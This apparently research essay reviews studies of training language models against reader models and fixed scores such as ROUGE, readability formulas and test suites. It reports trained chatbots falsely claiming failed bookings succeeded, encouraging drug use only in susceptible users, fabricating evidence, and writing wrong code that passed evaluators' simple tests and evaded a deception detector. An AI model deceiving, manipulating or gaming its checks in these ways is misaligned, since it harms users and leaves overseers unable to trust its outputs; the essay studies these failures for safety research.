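In one task, the chatbot's booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users who took up a harmful activity such as smoking enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation. This gave the chatbot an incentive to steer users toward the activity, and it learned to leave out the risks. The researchers concede that this second setup is unrealistic.

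In a therapy task, only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging desires such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage those desires in these users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It identified the susceptible users from cues in their background descriptions, even in a version that didn't describe them as gullible. On published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the untrained chatbot. All of the users were simulated, though a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues found related effects with real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

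Williams and colleagues point out that a generator usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its output, so training can reward only tricks that work on average. The same is true when a generic reader model scores an explanation of a circuit. If the developer instead builds a model of each engineer and gives the generator the reader's identity, training starts to reward tricks that work on one engineer.

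Both Williams's group and Wei's tried to remove the bad behaviour while keeping a score based on readers:

| Attempted fix | What improved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety training data (Williams and colleagues) | Scores on safety benchmarks | Harmful behaviour barely fell, even when 75% of the data came from safety sets |
| Discarding conversations that an AI judge found harmful (Williams and colleagues) | The chatbot stopped lying about bookings | It steered users away from booking instead |
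| Defining the forbidden tactics in the prompt (Wei and colleagues) | 6% to 14% fewer forbidden tactics before training | The prosecutors returned to them during training |
| Training the model to recognize fabrications (Wei and colleagues) | Near-perfect recognition | About as many forbidden tactics as before |
| Subtracting a penalty for each forbidden tactic (Wei and colleagues) | Forbidden tactics fell by more than half | Persuasion improved much less, and distortion fell less than pressure did |

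The penalty worked best of Wei's fixes. It also moves towards a fixed score, because people write the list of forbidden tactics in advance. But it still relies on another language model to detect when a prosecutor has used one.

### Where the reader model stops being accurate

If a developer optimizes outputs hard enough against a learned model of readers, the outputs stop working on people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the standard reference for this example of Goodhart's law.

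The usual explanation is that the model is accurate only on inputs similar to its training data. Gârbacea (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to score outputs, are especially uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Averaging preferences over many people makes this worse, because the model can't distinguish cases where everyone agrees from cases where opinion is evenly split.

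A developer who searches harder for explanations with a high predicted reaction can end up with worse ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people's real reactions to explanations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a reader model predicts them with a typical error of 0.2. But one explanation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, meaning so unlike the training data that the typical error is 3. Among explanations with a predicted reaction above 3, about 1% are unfamiliar, and the average real reaction is 3.1. Among those with a predicted reaction above 5, 92% are unfamiliar, and the average real reaction is only 1.0.

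Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, state a formal version of the condition. They estimate how readers would respond to an optimized model by reweighting responses to texts that people have already read:

V = (1/n) × Σ [P_f(X_i) / P_R(X_i)] × Y_i

Here Y_i is a reader's response to text X_i, P_R(X_i) is the probability of that text in the original data, and P_f(X_i) is its probability under the optimized model. The method requires overlap, meaning the optimized model can produce only texts that could have appeared in the original data. Lin and colleagues think this requirement will rarely be a problem in practice, partly because developers often first train the model on the same kind of text.

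But overlap can hold even when the data are very sparse. If a text is a thousand times more likely under the optimized model than in the data, and only one person read it, that person's response counts a thousand times, so the estimate may depend on their mood.

A reader model can also be wrong about ordinary text. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. The phrase appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.993 times in 2026, and papers written by a recent GPT model used it at about twice the 2026 rate. Two of the researchers judged a thousand uses without knowing which papers they came from, and found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying but about a tenth of the 2026 ones.

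The group then used four open reward models to score three versions of 424 sentences: the original, one with the "rather than" clause deleted, and one with a neutral clause of the same length in its place. All four models gave the originals the highest average score. But the neutral clause produced between 54% and 70% of the original clause's gain over the shortened version, so most of the gain came from the added length. For three of the four models, the gain was larger for original clauses that had annoyed one particular judge of the two.

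Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from rating one response at a time. A single careful contrast can look like honesty, and people who rate short answers never see forty of them in the same paper. Their evidence that preference training caused the habit is weaker. Tülu 3 8B, an open model with saved versions from each stage of training, used the phrase no more often after preference training than before.

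Because readers can notice padding and stock phrases much as they notice an unreadable explanation, these failures make a learned reader model less different from a fixed score. A learned reader model is most dangerous under moderate optimization, when the search is strong enough to find what influences people and the model still predicts their reactions correctly. Improving the model would extend this danger to stronger optimization.

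### What the generators already knew

Every generator in these experiments had learned from human writing before anyone scored it against a reader. Wei and colleagues counted about one fabrication per case before their training began, and Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy at the start of reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore measure how much a score based on readers strengthens behaviors that were already partly present. They can't show how much a system trained only on circuits or formal proofs would learn about people from such a score, or whether it would discover manipulation at all.

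El and Zou come closest to testing the effect of knowing more about readers. In one version of their training, the generator also learned to predict what the simulated audience thought of each message. On average, this produced about as much misaligned behaviour as learning from the audience's choices alone, perhaps because the generator could already guess what the audience thought.

None of these experiments also trained the same generator on a fixed score, such as length, and compared what readers believed afterward. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the prosecutors' inventions came from the juror's reactions and how many would have appeared under any score that doesn't reward accuracy.

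## What do systems produce when the score is a fixed formula or word list?

The second claim behind a fixed vocabulary is that readers notice when the score fails, because over-optimized outputs become unreadable. Researchers have trained text summarization and simplification systems on fixed formulas for about a decade, which provides some evidence for checking this claim. Few of them were interested in manipulation, but they recorded what went wrong as they tried to produce better summaries.

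### Summaries with the right words in them

ROUGE, a fixed formula commonly used to score summaries, measures how many words a machine's summary shares with one a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words in any order. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of a system that summarizes news articles. One learned to imitate human summaries, one learned to raise its ROUGE-L score, and one did both. For 100 articles, five crowd-workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

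| Training | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Overlap score only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the formula alone gave the highest overlap but by far the lowest readability. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that optimizing for the formula erodes what such a system had learned about ordinary language.

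So far this is the failure that the claim predicts, but one of the sample summaries is misleading as well as unreadable. The source article is about Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The overlap-only system's summary breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It also wrongly states that Button out-qualified and finished ahead of another driver, Nico Rosberg. Hamilton did that, and Button never started the race.

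The formula probably didn't cause this error, because all three summaries of the article contain a false statement. The system trained on both goals wrote that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is wrong but reads almost normally. Paulus and colleagues present the mixed training as the solution to the readability problem, and their ratings support this. But the mixed training also removed the broken sentences, which would have given readers a reason to distrust the rest of the summary.

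Overlap formulas are bad at detecting errors like these. Suppose the human summary is "Hamilton finished ahead of Rosberg". If a system writes "Rosberg finished ahead of Hamilton", it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it uses the same five words. Its ROUGE-L score is 60%, because three of the five words appear in the same order. The accurate paraphrase "Rosberg came in behind Hamilton" gets a ROUGE-L score of only 20%.

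In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with a reader model on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the reader model on tens of thousands of human choices between two summaries. They generated many summaries of each post, kept the one that scored highest by each measure, and recorded how often people preferred it to a summary written by a person. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting by the reader model. ROUGE matched people's preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from an ordinary model, but only about 50% of the time, the same as chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback.

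When Stiennon and colleagues trained a system hard enough against an early version of the reader model, that model also failed, and people came to prefer the summaries it rated lower. But the reader model could detect reversed roles, which word overlap largely misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, the larger reader model rated the original higher 97.2% of the time. A score that leaves out readers' judgments avoids their weaknesses but loses their ability to notice that a summary has the facts backwards.

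### The shortest program that works

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a search for the shortest possible version of a given computer program, using a fixed vocabulary of instructions for a Motorola processor. The superoptimizer tried every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on. It ran each candidate on a few inputs and stopped at the first one whose outputs matched those of the original program.

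One target was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A standard compiler needed nine instructions. Most programmers would need eight, and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a program with four, which uses two of the processor's storage slots, called registers. The number starts in the first register, and the answer ends up in the second:

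1. Add the first register to itself. This moves the number's sign into the carry flag, a single bit that normally records overflow.
2. Subtract the second register and the carry flag from the second register. Whatever it held before, it now holds −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first register. This sets the carry flag unless the number was zero.
4. Add the second register to itself, plus the carry flag. The result is −1, 0 or 1, as required.

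Massalin calls the program's logic "really convoluted" and expects readers to wonder where the usual conditional jumps went. The program is a good example of output that is unreadable at first but harmless. Massalin explains it in one paragraph, and its opening trick also appears in the shortest jump-free program for absolute values, so a reader who has learned the trick can use it again.

The circumstances were unusually favourable, though, because the length score ranked only programs that had already passed a correctness test, as it does for machine-checked proofs. The programs were also short enough, at about 4 to 13 instructions, for Massalin to check by hand, and none turned out to be wrong.

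### Common words and short sentences

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, trained a small language model to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. They began with a standard formula, the Automated Readability Index, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

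Training on this formula was unstable, and the model often collapsed its outputs into very compressed summaries, sometimes a single sentence. The formula doesn't measure how much of the abstract a summary keeps, so a ten-word sentence whose words average four letters scores 2.4, or about second grade, no matter what it leaves out. This failure differs from the one the claim predicts. A single short sentence is easy to read, but someone who hasn't seen the abstract can't tell what is missing.

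Wang and colleagues then split the score into two parts:

reward = 4.0 × (word accessibility) − b × (words per sentence)

A word's accessibility is the natural logarithm of its frequency per billion words of English Wikipedia. Accessibility is 11.8 for "big" and 7.3 for "colossal". The researchers tried values of b from 0.05 to 0.2. When b is 0.2, raising average accessibility by 0.05 increases the score as much as shortening the average sentence by one word.

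The researchers expected that a model trained on this reward alone might repeat a common word, as in "is is is". To prevent this, they also penalized the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, which had learned from summaries that scientists wrote for non-specialists. The training therefore still depended on human writing, even though the reward contained no information about readers' reactions.

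The model gamed the score more subtly by ending some abstracts with stock phrases such as "All rights reserved" and "(show more)", which lower the average sentence length. These endings became more common as training went on, and they appeared within a few hundred steps when the researchers raised b to 0.5. The phrases do little harm because readers can easily see that they are meaningless.

Wang and colleagues saw readability scores level off during training, then shift rapidly as the model began to sacrifice language quality and relevance. They stopped training early and reported the version saved just before that shift. Its abstracts were about six school grades easier to read than the originals, at roughly high-school level. The result therefore applies to moderate optimization of a fixed score, with people watching for problems.

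At that level the text was mostly fluent, so its accuracy matters more. One original abstract stated that zinc ions at high concentrations inhibit the outward movement of a channel protein's voltage sensor. The simplified version said zinc "prevents the channel's parts from moving". The three people checking the outputs (a librarian, a computational linguist and an information scientist) could not tell whether dropping "outward" had distorted the claim, and they gave priority to the general meaning.

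A reader without a college degree would have no reason to question that sentence. It is short and uses common words, both of which raise the reward, but it may be wrong in a way that only a specialist would notice. The reward may not have caused this particular omission, since any simplification loses some detail. But dropping a qualification raises the reward when it makes the sentence shorter or its words more common.

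### Covering a learner's word list

The closest match to a primitive set is a system for people learning a foreign language. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, trained a model called Re-RIGHT to rewrite Wikipedia articles using words that learners at a given level should know. For English, they used a published list of 9,413 words sorted into six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2. The main score is

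coverage = (content words at or below the target level) / (all content words).

Content words exclude names and function words such as "the". Words not on the list count as too hard. If a text for level A2 has 40 content words and 30 of them are A1 or A2 words, its coverage is 75%. The reward is the improvement in coverage over the original article.

Jeong and colleagues added two other scores. For the first, a small language model checks whether each original sentence and its rewrite imply each other, giving full marks if both implications hold and half marks if only one does. For the second, a larger language model rates how natural the rewrite sounds from 0 to 100, with instructions to penalize repetitive or template-like phrasing. Because this larger model acts as a learned model of a reader, the complete system doesn't test a word list alone.

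Training with all three scores raised average coverage in English from 72.6% to 81.6%. The meaning score rose from 75.3 to 80.8, while the naturalness score fell from 86.9 to 82.9. The researchers also removed one score at a time. The results below are averages over English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

| Scores used in training | Coverage | Meaning preserved | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
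| Word list, meaning check and judge | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Word list and meaning check | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |
| Word list and judge | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |

Without the judge, coverage is highest and the writing falls in the range that the judge's instructions label "frequently unnatural", though it mostly keeps its meaning. This is good evidence that optimizing against a fixed vocabulary fails visibly, as long as something else protects the meaning.

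Without the meaning check, the text sounds exactly as natural as the full system's, but its meaning score is 27.9 points lower. A learner would find nothing odd about the language and would often come away with something the original didn't state. The judge gave good marks even though it had the original next to each rewrite. Developers who notice that a word list produces stilted text might well add a fluency judge, but this result suggests they could end up with a failure that is harder to see.

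Jeong and colleagues did not train a model on the word list alone, so the table can't show whether training for coverage alone would also destroy the meaning. Language models scored both meaning and naturalness, and no learners read the texts.

One of their failure cases shows that the two kinds of problem can occur together. A Wikipedia article describes the astronaut Judith Resnik as an electrical, software and biomedical engineer who died in the Challenger disaster. In the beginner's version, she "worked in electricity, software, medicine" and died in "the Space Shuttle Challenger problem". The paper lists this as an example of ungrammatical or unnatural writing, and readers may well notice that "problem" is an odd word here. They are less likely to question "medicine", and could conclude that Resnik treated patients.

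### Formulas that reward padding

Some fixed scores push systems to write too much. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion, 2026) used SARI, a formula that compares the words a system adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human simplification. The model often kept writing past the end of the sentence until it reached the maximum length. These outputs often scored higher than the same outputs cut short, because the extra text had more chances to match words in the human version.

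Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a penalty once an output ran more than five words over the human version:

penalty = exp(−4 × excess words / length of the human version)

If the human version has 20 words and the model writes 30, the model keeps exp(−2), or about 14%, of its reward. During training, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost half to between 0 and 5%.

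Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *AffectGPT-RL*, with a model that names the emotions of people in videos. Their formula compared the model's words with human labels, using a fixed scheme that groups related emotions. The formula didn't penalize synonyms, and every additional word might match a label, so the model learned to produce long lists. They tried three length penalties, and each stopped the overlong lists. Performance was 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one, so the extra words had added very little.

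In the amplifier example, a learned reader model favoured the padded explanation because people like reassurance. These two systems padded their outputs even though their scores didn't involve a reader. Description length doesn't reward padding, since every extra symbol makes the score worse, but other fixed formulas do. A long, detailed answer can convince readers regardless of why the system wrote it.

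### Reasoning that only has to reach the right answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers often train them by checking the final answer against a known solution. This is another fixed score, and it barely constrains the wording of the trace.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero in this way and reported in 2025 that the traces were hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next model, R1, it added a fixed score, the proportion of words in the trace that are in the target language. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance in return for more readable traces. The score can keep a trace in English, but it doesn't measure whether the English makes sense.

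Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced reasoning traces with nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters. Their final answers were coherent, so someone who read only the answer would not notice the problem.

The size of this effect is uncertain. A forum post, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the R1 experiment with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in Jose's paper. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original traces had scored above 7. A commenter on the post had also struggled to reproduce the result. Some of the nonsense may therefore have come from how the first company ran the model rather than from the model's training.

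OpenAI's o3 has produced stranger text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on another post, *The unintelligibility is ours*, doubts that this is an efficient private code, since such a code would hardly need to repeat a word. The commenter thinks o3's style slowly drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. If so, the text became unreadable without any pressure to deceive.

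Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful reasoning traces are to weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. They cut correct traces off at different points and gave the fragments to small language models, which had to finish the problem. A trace's transfer utility is how often the small models succeeded, averaged over the cut-off points.

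More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh out of twelve for transfer utility. The pattern is weak, though, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for transfer utility while tied for third in accuracy. The twelve models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that training on correct answers makes traces harder to follow.

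Length mattered more, and longer traces were more useful to the small models (a correlation of +0.68). This counts against rewarding brevity to get readable outputs, because the steps that a strong model can skip are often the steps that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues also scored traces with three reward models. On problems that all twelve models had solved, those scores had almost no relation to transfer utility, so using them to select traces would not have favored the easier ones either.

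### Did anyone check what readers believed?

Almost none of these studies measured whether an output misled anyone. Paulus and colleagues asked raters who could see the original article to judge readability and relevance. Stiennon and colleagues asked people which summary they preferred. Jeong's group relied on automated scores, and the Catalan study collected no human ratings. To find out whether readers are misled, researchers would have to show people only the output, ask them what they believe, and compare their answers with the original. Without such a test, the lack of reported persuasion is very weak evidence that fixed scores don't produce it.

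Wang and colleagues checked for false statements and found none, but they read only ten outputs from each model. If one output in ten were unfaithful, a sample of ten would still contain none about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In a less formal look at over-optimized versions, they also noticed that the model may invent content in simple, short or heavily hedged phrases, which would be easy to read.

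Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, checked their results more carefully, though they chose training examples with a learned model of text difficulty rather than a fixed score. Three native speakers rated 60 simplified texts for missing information, changed facts and unsupported additions. The texts for A2 and B1 learners did especially well, and those for beginners less so. The raters could compare each text with its original, which a learner can't do, but similar ratings for a system trained on a word list would already be an improvement.

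Another experiment by Roytburg and colleagues comes closest to testing whether readers are misled. They gave small language models complete reasoning traces, some of which led to wrong answers, and asked whether each trace was correct. Some errors were the models' own, and a larger model had planted others. If unreadable outputs fail safely, a reader who can't follow a trace should not accept it.

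On the mathematics problems, by contrast, the main test reader, Phi-3-Mini, tended to catch a smaller share of the errors in traces from models with low transfer utility, whose traces were harder to follow. The correlation between transfer utility and the share of errors caught was 0.62 for planted errors and 0.71 for natural ones. Phi-3-Mini also raised more false alarms about those models' correct traces. On the logic problems, transfer utility had no clear relation to the share of errors caught, and on the science questions no useful relation remained after the researchers accounted for length. People may be more willing than a small language model to stop and say that they can't follow a trace.

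## Can a fixed score reward the same things that fool readers?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether a machine's answer was correct when the reasoning was hard to follow, the kind of task that Phi-3-Mini struggled with. Two of the study's three training scores were learned reader models. The third was a fixed formula, and the model trained on it also misled people.

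### The two simplest tests

In the reading task, a model saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained the model against one of two reader models. One imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other predicted which of two chatbot replies users would prefer.

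In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own inputs. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reader model, so they first watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. The researchers therefore used a fixed score, which was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more programs from the starting model could pass it. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

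| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of human verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, model of chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that wrong outputs became more convincing. With the first reader model, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

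The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors on those programs, although with so few people the result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

One of the programming problems gives a list of 1s and −1s and asks whether rearranging the list could make a given stretch of it sum to zero. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the tests. Its main logic was in a short function called "check", where evaluators could easily see the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the tests, and its logic was spread across nested loops with no such function. Evaluators couldn't work out what it did, so they wrote their own tests, and the program passed all of them.

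The evaluators knew that program was unreadable, but it still misled them. The second claim behind a fixed vocabulary is that readers notice when the score fails, which assumes that they reject what they can't follow. These evaluators instead switched to another way of checking, which the score had trained the model to pass. In general, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than the starting model's, and they often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

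In the reading task, both models invented evidence. The starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched sides partway through. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented quotations more relevant, which removed the obvious mistakes that had warned readers about the ones they couldn't see.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on full correctness. In programming, this score gave a point only for passing all of a problem's tests, so it was just as fixed as the two-test score. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. Evaluators became more confident about the programs, and their confidence matched the programs' quality better. In the reading task, the score depended only on which answer the model chose. The model's arguments for its answers were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were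 unsure.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test score. Other researchers had used a similar detector on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it scored 99.3% on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks flawed programs as more suspicious than sound ones. Perhaps the detector responds to a model knowingly doing something wrong, which the two-test training never required. Developers who plan to inspect a technical system's computations for signs of deception could have the same trouble, because a program can mislead people without any deception behind it.

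### Where the score and the reader's check overlap

An invented example shows how the two-test score could have this effect. Suppose a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing any simple test, independently of the others, and an evaluator approves it if it passes two such tests. Without training, the evaluator approves 25% of wrong programs. If training guarantees that programs pass one of the two tests, the figure rises to 50%. If it guarantees that they pass both, the evaluator approves every wrong program. Training on a test that the evaluator never runs leaves the figure at 25%.

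Overlap isn't harmful in itself, though. The full-correctness score also includes every simple test in the benchmark, but a program that passes those and fails a harder one gets no credit. A fixed score encourages misleading outputs when it rewards wrong outputs that pass the reader's own check.

This matters for r, the correlation between score and persuasiveness in the selection formula. The two-test score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Full correctness had a correlation of 0.49. Using these correlations as r, choosing the best of 100 candidates adds 1.48 standard deviations of persuasion with the two-test score and 1.23 with full correctness. The actual difference in danger between the two scores was larger than these results suggest.

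The reason is that people approve many correct programs because they are correct. To find out whether a score favours misleading outputs, a developer needs the correlation that remains when correctness is held constant:

r′ = (r_SP − r_SQ × r_QP) / √((1 − r_SQ²) × (1 − r_QP²))

Here S is the score, P is the reader's approval and Q is correctness. For the two-test score, r_SP is 0.59 and r_QP is 0.49. If the correlation between the score and correctness, r_SQ, is 0.6, then r′ is 0.42. If it is 0.4 or 0.8, r′ is 0.49 or 0.38, so the answer doesn't depend much on the assumption. A score that is identical to correctness can't vary once correctness is held constant, so it has no remaining correlation for selection to exploit. (The selection formula assumes normal distributions and these scores are pass or fail, so it is only a rough guide here.)

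The experiment leaves open one other explanation, that two tests out of 34 are a weak measure of correctness and let many wrong programs through, whether or not evaluators use the same tests. To separate this weakness from the effect of overlap, somebody would have to train the same model on two obscure tests that evaluators would never think to write, and then see how often people approve its wrong programs.

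Wen and colleagues picked simple tests because people use simple tests, so their fixed score contained information about readers. But a developer could have picked the same two tests because they run quickly, and training would have produced the same programs. A score can therefore contain information about readers by coincidence, even if nobody thought about them when writing it. The only way to find out is to compare what the score rewards with what readers check.

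Some fixed scores reward little that would also fool readers. Wen and colleagues say the summarizer trained on word overlap gamed its score without misleading people, since its summaries were barely readable. Readers have no reference summary to count matching words against, so a high count does little to make them trust the summary.

### How far to trust the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that this left the model without enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reader models didn't get the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right, and the model could learn to sound convincing but not to be correct.

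They reran the training with only the reader model based on chatbot preferences. This time, both the reader model and the language model saw the full passage, and the language model was a newer one that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so they can't say whether people would still have approved more of the remaining wrong answers.

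Wen's team replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited time and information. Those limits are reasonable to study, but they make the reading results weak evidence about reader models that can see what they are judging. The criticism also fits the overlap explanation. A judge without the passage rewards arguments for how they sound, and a person with three minutes to check 5,000 tokens probably does the same. Giving the judge the passage lets it reward correct answers instead.

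The programming result, which matters more for fixed scores, is less affected by this. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training, and Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. They noticed that it could write at most 384 tokens per program. A program that ran over the limit was likely to fail its tests, so the model may have learned to write dense code to fit. If so, some of the obscurity that misled evaluators came from the length limit. Nobody has tested this, but it would mean that rewarding short outputs to make them readable could make them harder to read.

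### Do people trust short explanations?

Readers may trust simple circuit explanations more than complicated ones. If so, a score that rewards brevity could overlap with their judgment, as the two tests did, even though nobody checks an explanation by counting its symbols.

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) studied this with invented diseases, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, while two other diseases cause one symptom each. Participants were asked for the most satisfying explanation, and 96% chose the single disease.

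That could be a sensible guess about which explanation is likelier, so in the next experiment Lombrozo told 144 students how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. If the diseases strike independently, an alien has a 50/750, or about 7%, chance of having the single disease and a (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67%, chance of having both of the others. The two-disease explanation is about ten times as likely, but 39% of participants still preferred the single disease.

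Overall, participants behaved as if they initially believed the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the other, then adjusted for the numbers more or less correctly. For example, when the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, starting odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the single disease would fall to 2 to 1. Those odds predict that 67% of people would choose the single disease, and 67% did.

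In a third experiment, participants saw pictures of individual aliens instead of totals and later estimated how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. In the version where it was half as likely as the alternative, people who had chosen it anyway estimated 19% on average, compared with 8% among people who had chosen the two diseases. Lombrozo argues that the choice distorted the estimate, rather than the reverse, because people overestimated the single disease only when it was at most half as likely as the alternative. If they had overestimated it for some unrelated reason, they should have done so in every version. A simple explanation may therefore change how readers remember the evidence against it.

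An AI that diagnoses faults in circuits could exploit this preference without any knowledge of psychology. Suppose an amplifier hums and overheats because two parts have failed. Blaming both symptoms on one part takes fewer symbols than describing two failures. A score that rewards shorter explanations therefore favours the wrong diagnosis, and the engineer who reads it might too.

Lombrozo also found that stating one more number corrects the bias. When participants learned how many aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of people who saw the same frequencies without that number. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one lowered the figure only to 46%, a drop that could have been chance. The added number was redundant because participants could have calculated it by multiplying two figures they already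 had. A score that penalizes length would therefore reward deleting it. Cutting repetition from an explanation can remove calculations that help readers.

### When simplicity is a good sign

People are often right to prefer simple explanations. One reason, which Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) mention, is that people may assume diseases are rare, so having one is generally more likely than having two. The same reasoning applies to circuits. If each of three faults occurs independently in 5% of amplifiers, a given fault is twenty times as likely as a given pair.

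There is also a formal argument. A complicated hypothesis can fit accidental features of the data and then predict new cases badly. Lombrozo lists several statistical rules that guard against this by favouring simpler hypotheses, and one of them is called minimum description length. In its basic form, it compares hypotheses by

total length = L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data once you have the hypothesis.

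The second term stops the rule from choosing an explanation just because it is short. Suppose that blaming one part takes 12 bits but leaves measurements that take another 20 bits to describe, while blaming two parts takes 20 bits and leaves only 2. The totals are 32 and 22 bits, so the rule picks the two-part diagnosis. A score that counts only the explanation compares 12 bits with 20 and picks the one-part diagnosis. It rewards an explanation for seeming simple but omits the term that made simplicity a good reason to trust it.

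Selection also weakens the evidence that simplicity normally provides. Suppose an engineer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a simple diagnosis is right. If the other evidence is balanced, she will believe it with 80% confidence. That may be about right for diagnoses written by colleagues. But if a system has learned to produce simple diagnoses whatever the fault, and half of them are wrong, she is badly overconfident. Developers could reduce the problem by telling readers that the system was rewarded for brevity, although it isn't clear how well people would adjust.

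### Simple is not the same as short

Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, which is only loosely related to the number of symbols. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, distinguish counting every cause in an explanation from counting only the causes it leaves unexplained. Suppose a fan stopped, and two parts of an amplifier overheated and failed. Mentioning the fan adds a cause and makes the explanation longer, but it reduces the unexplained causes from two to one. According to Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes overall. In this example, optimizing for a length score would remove the sentence that makes the explanation attractive.

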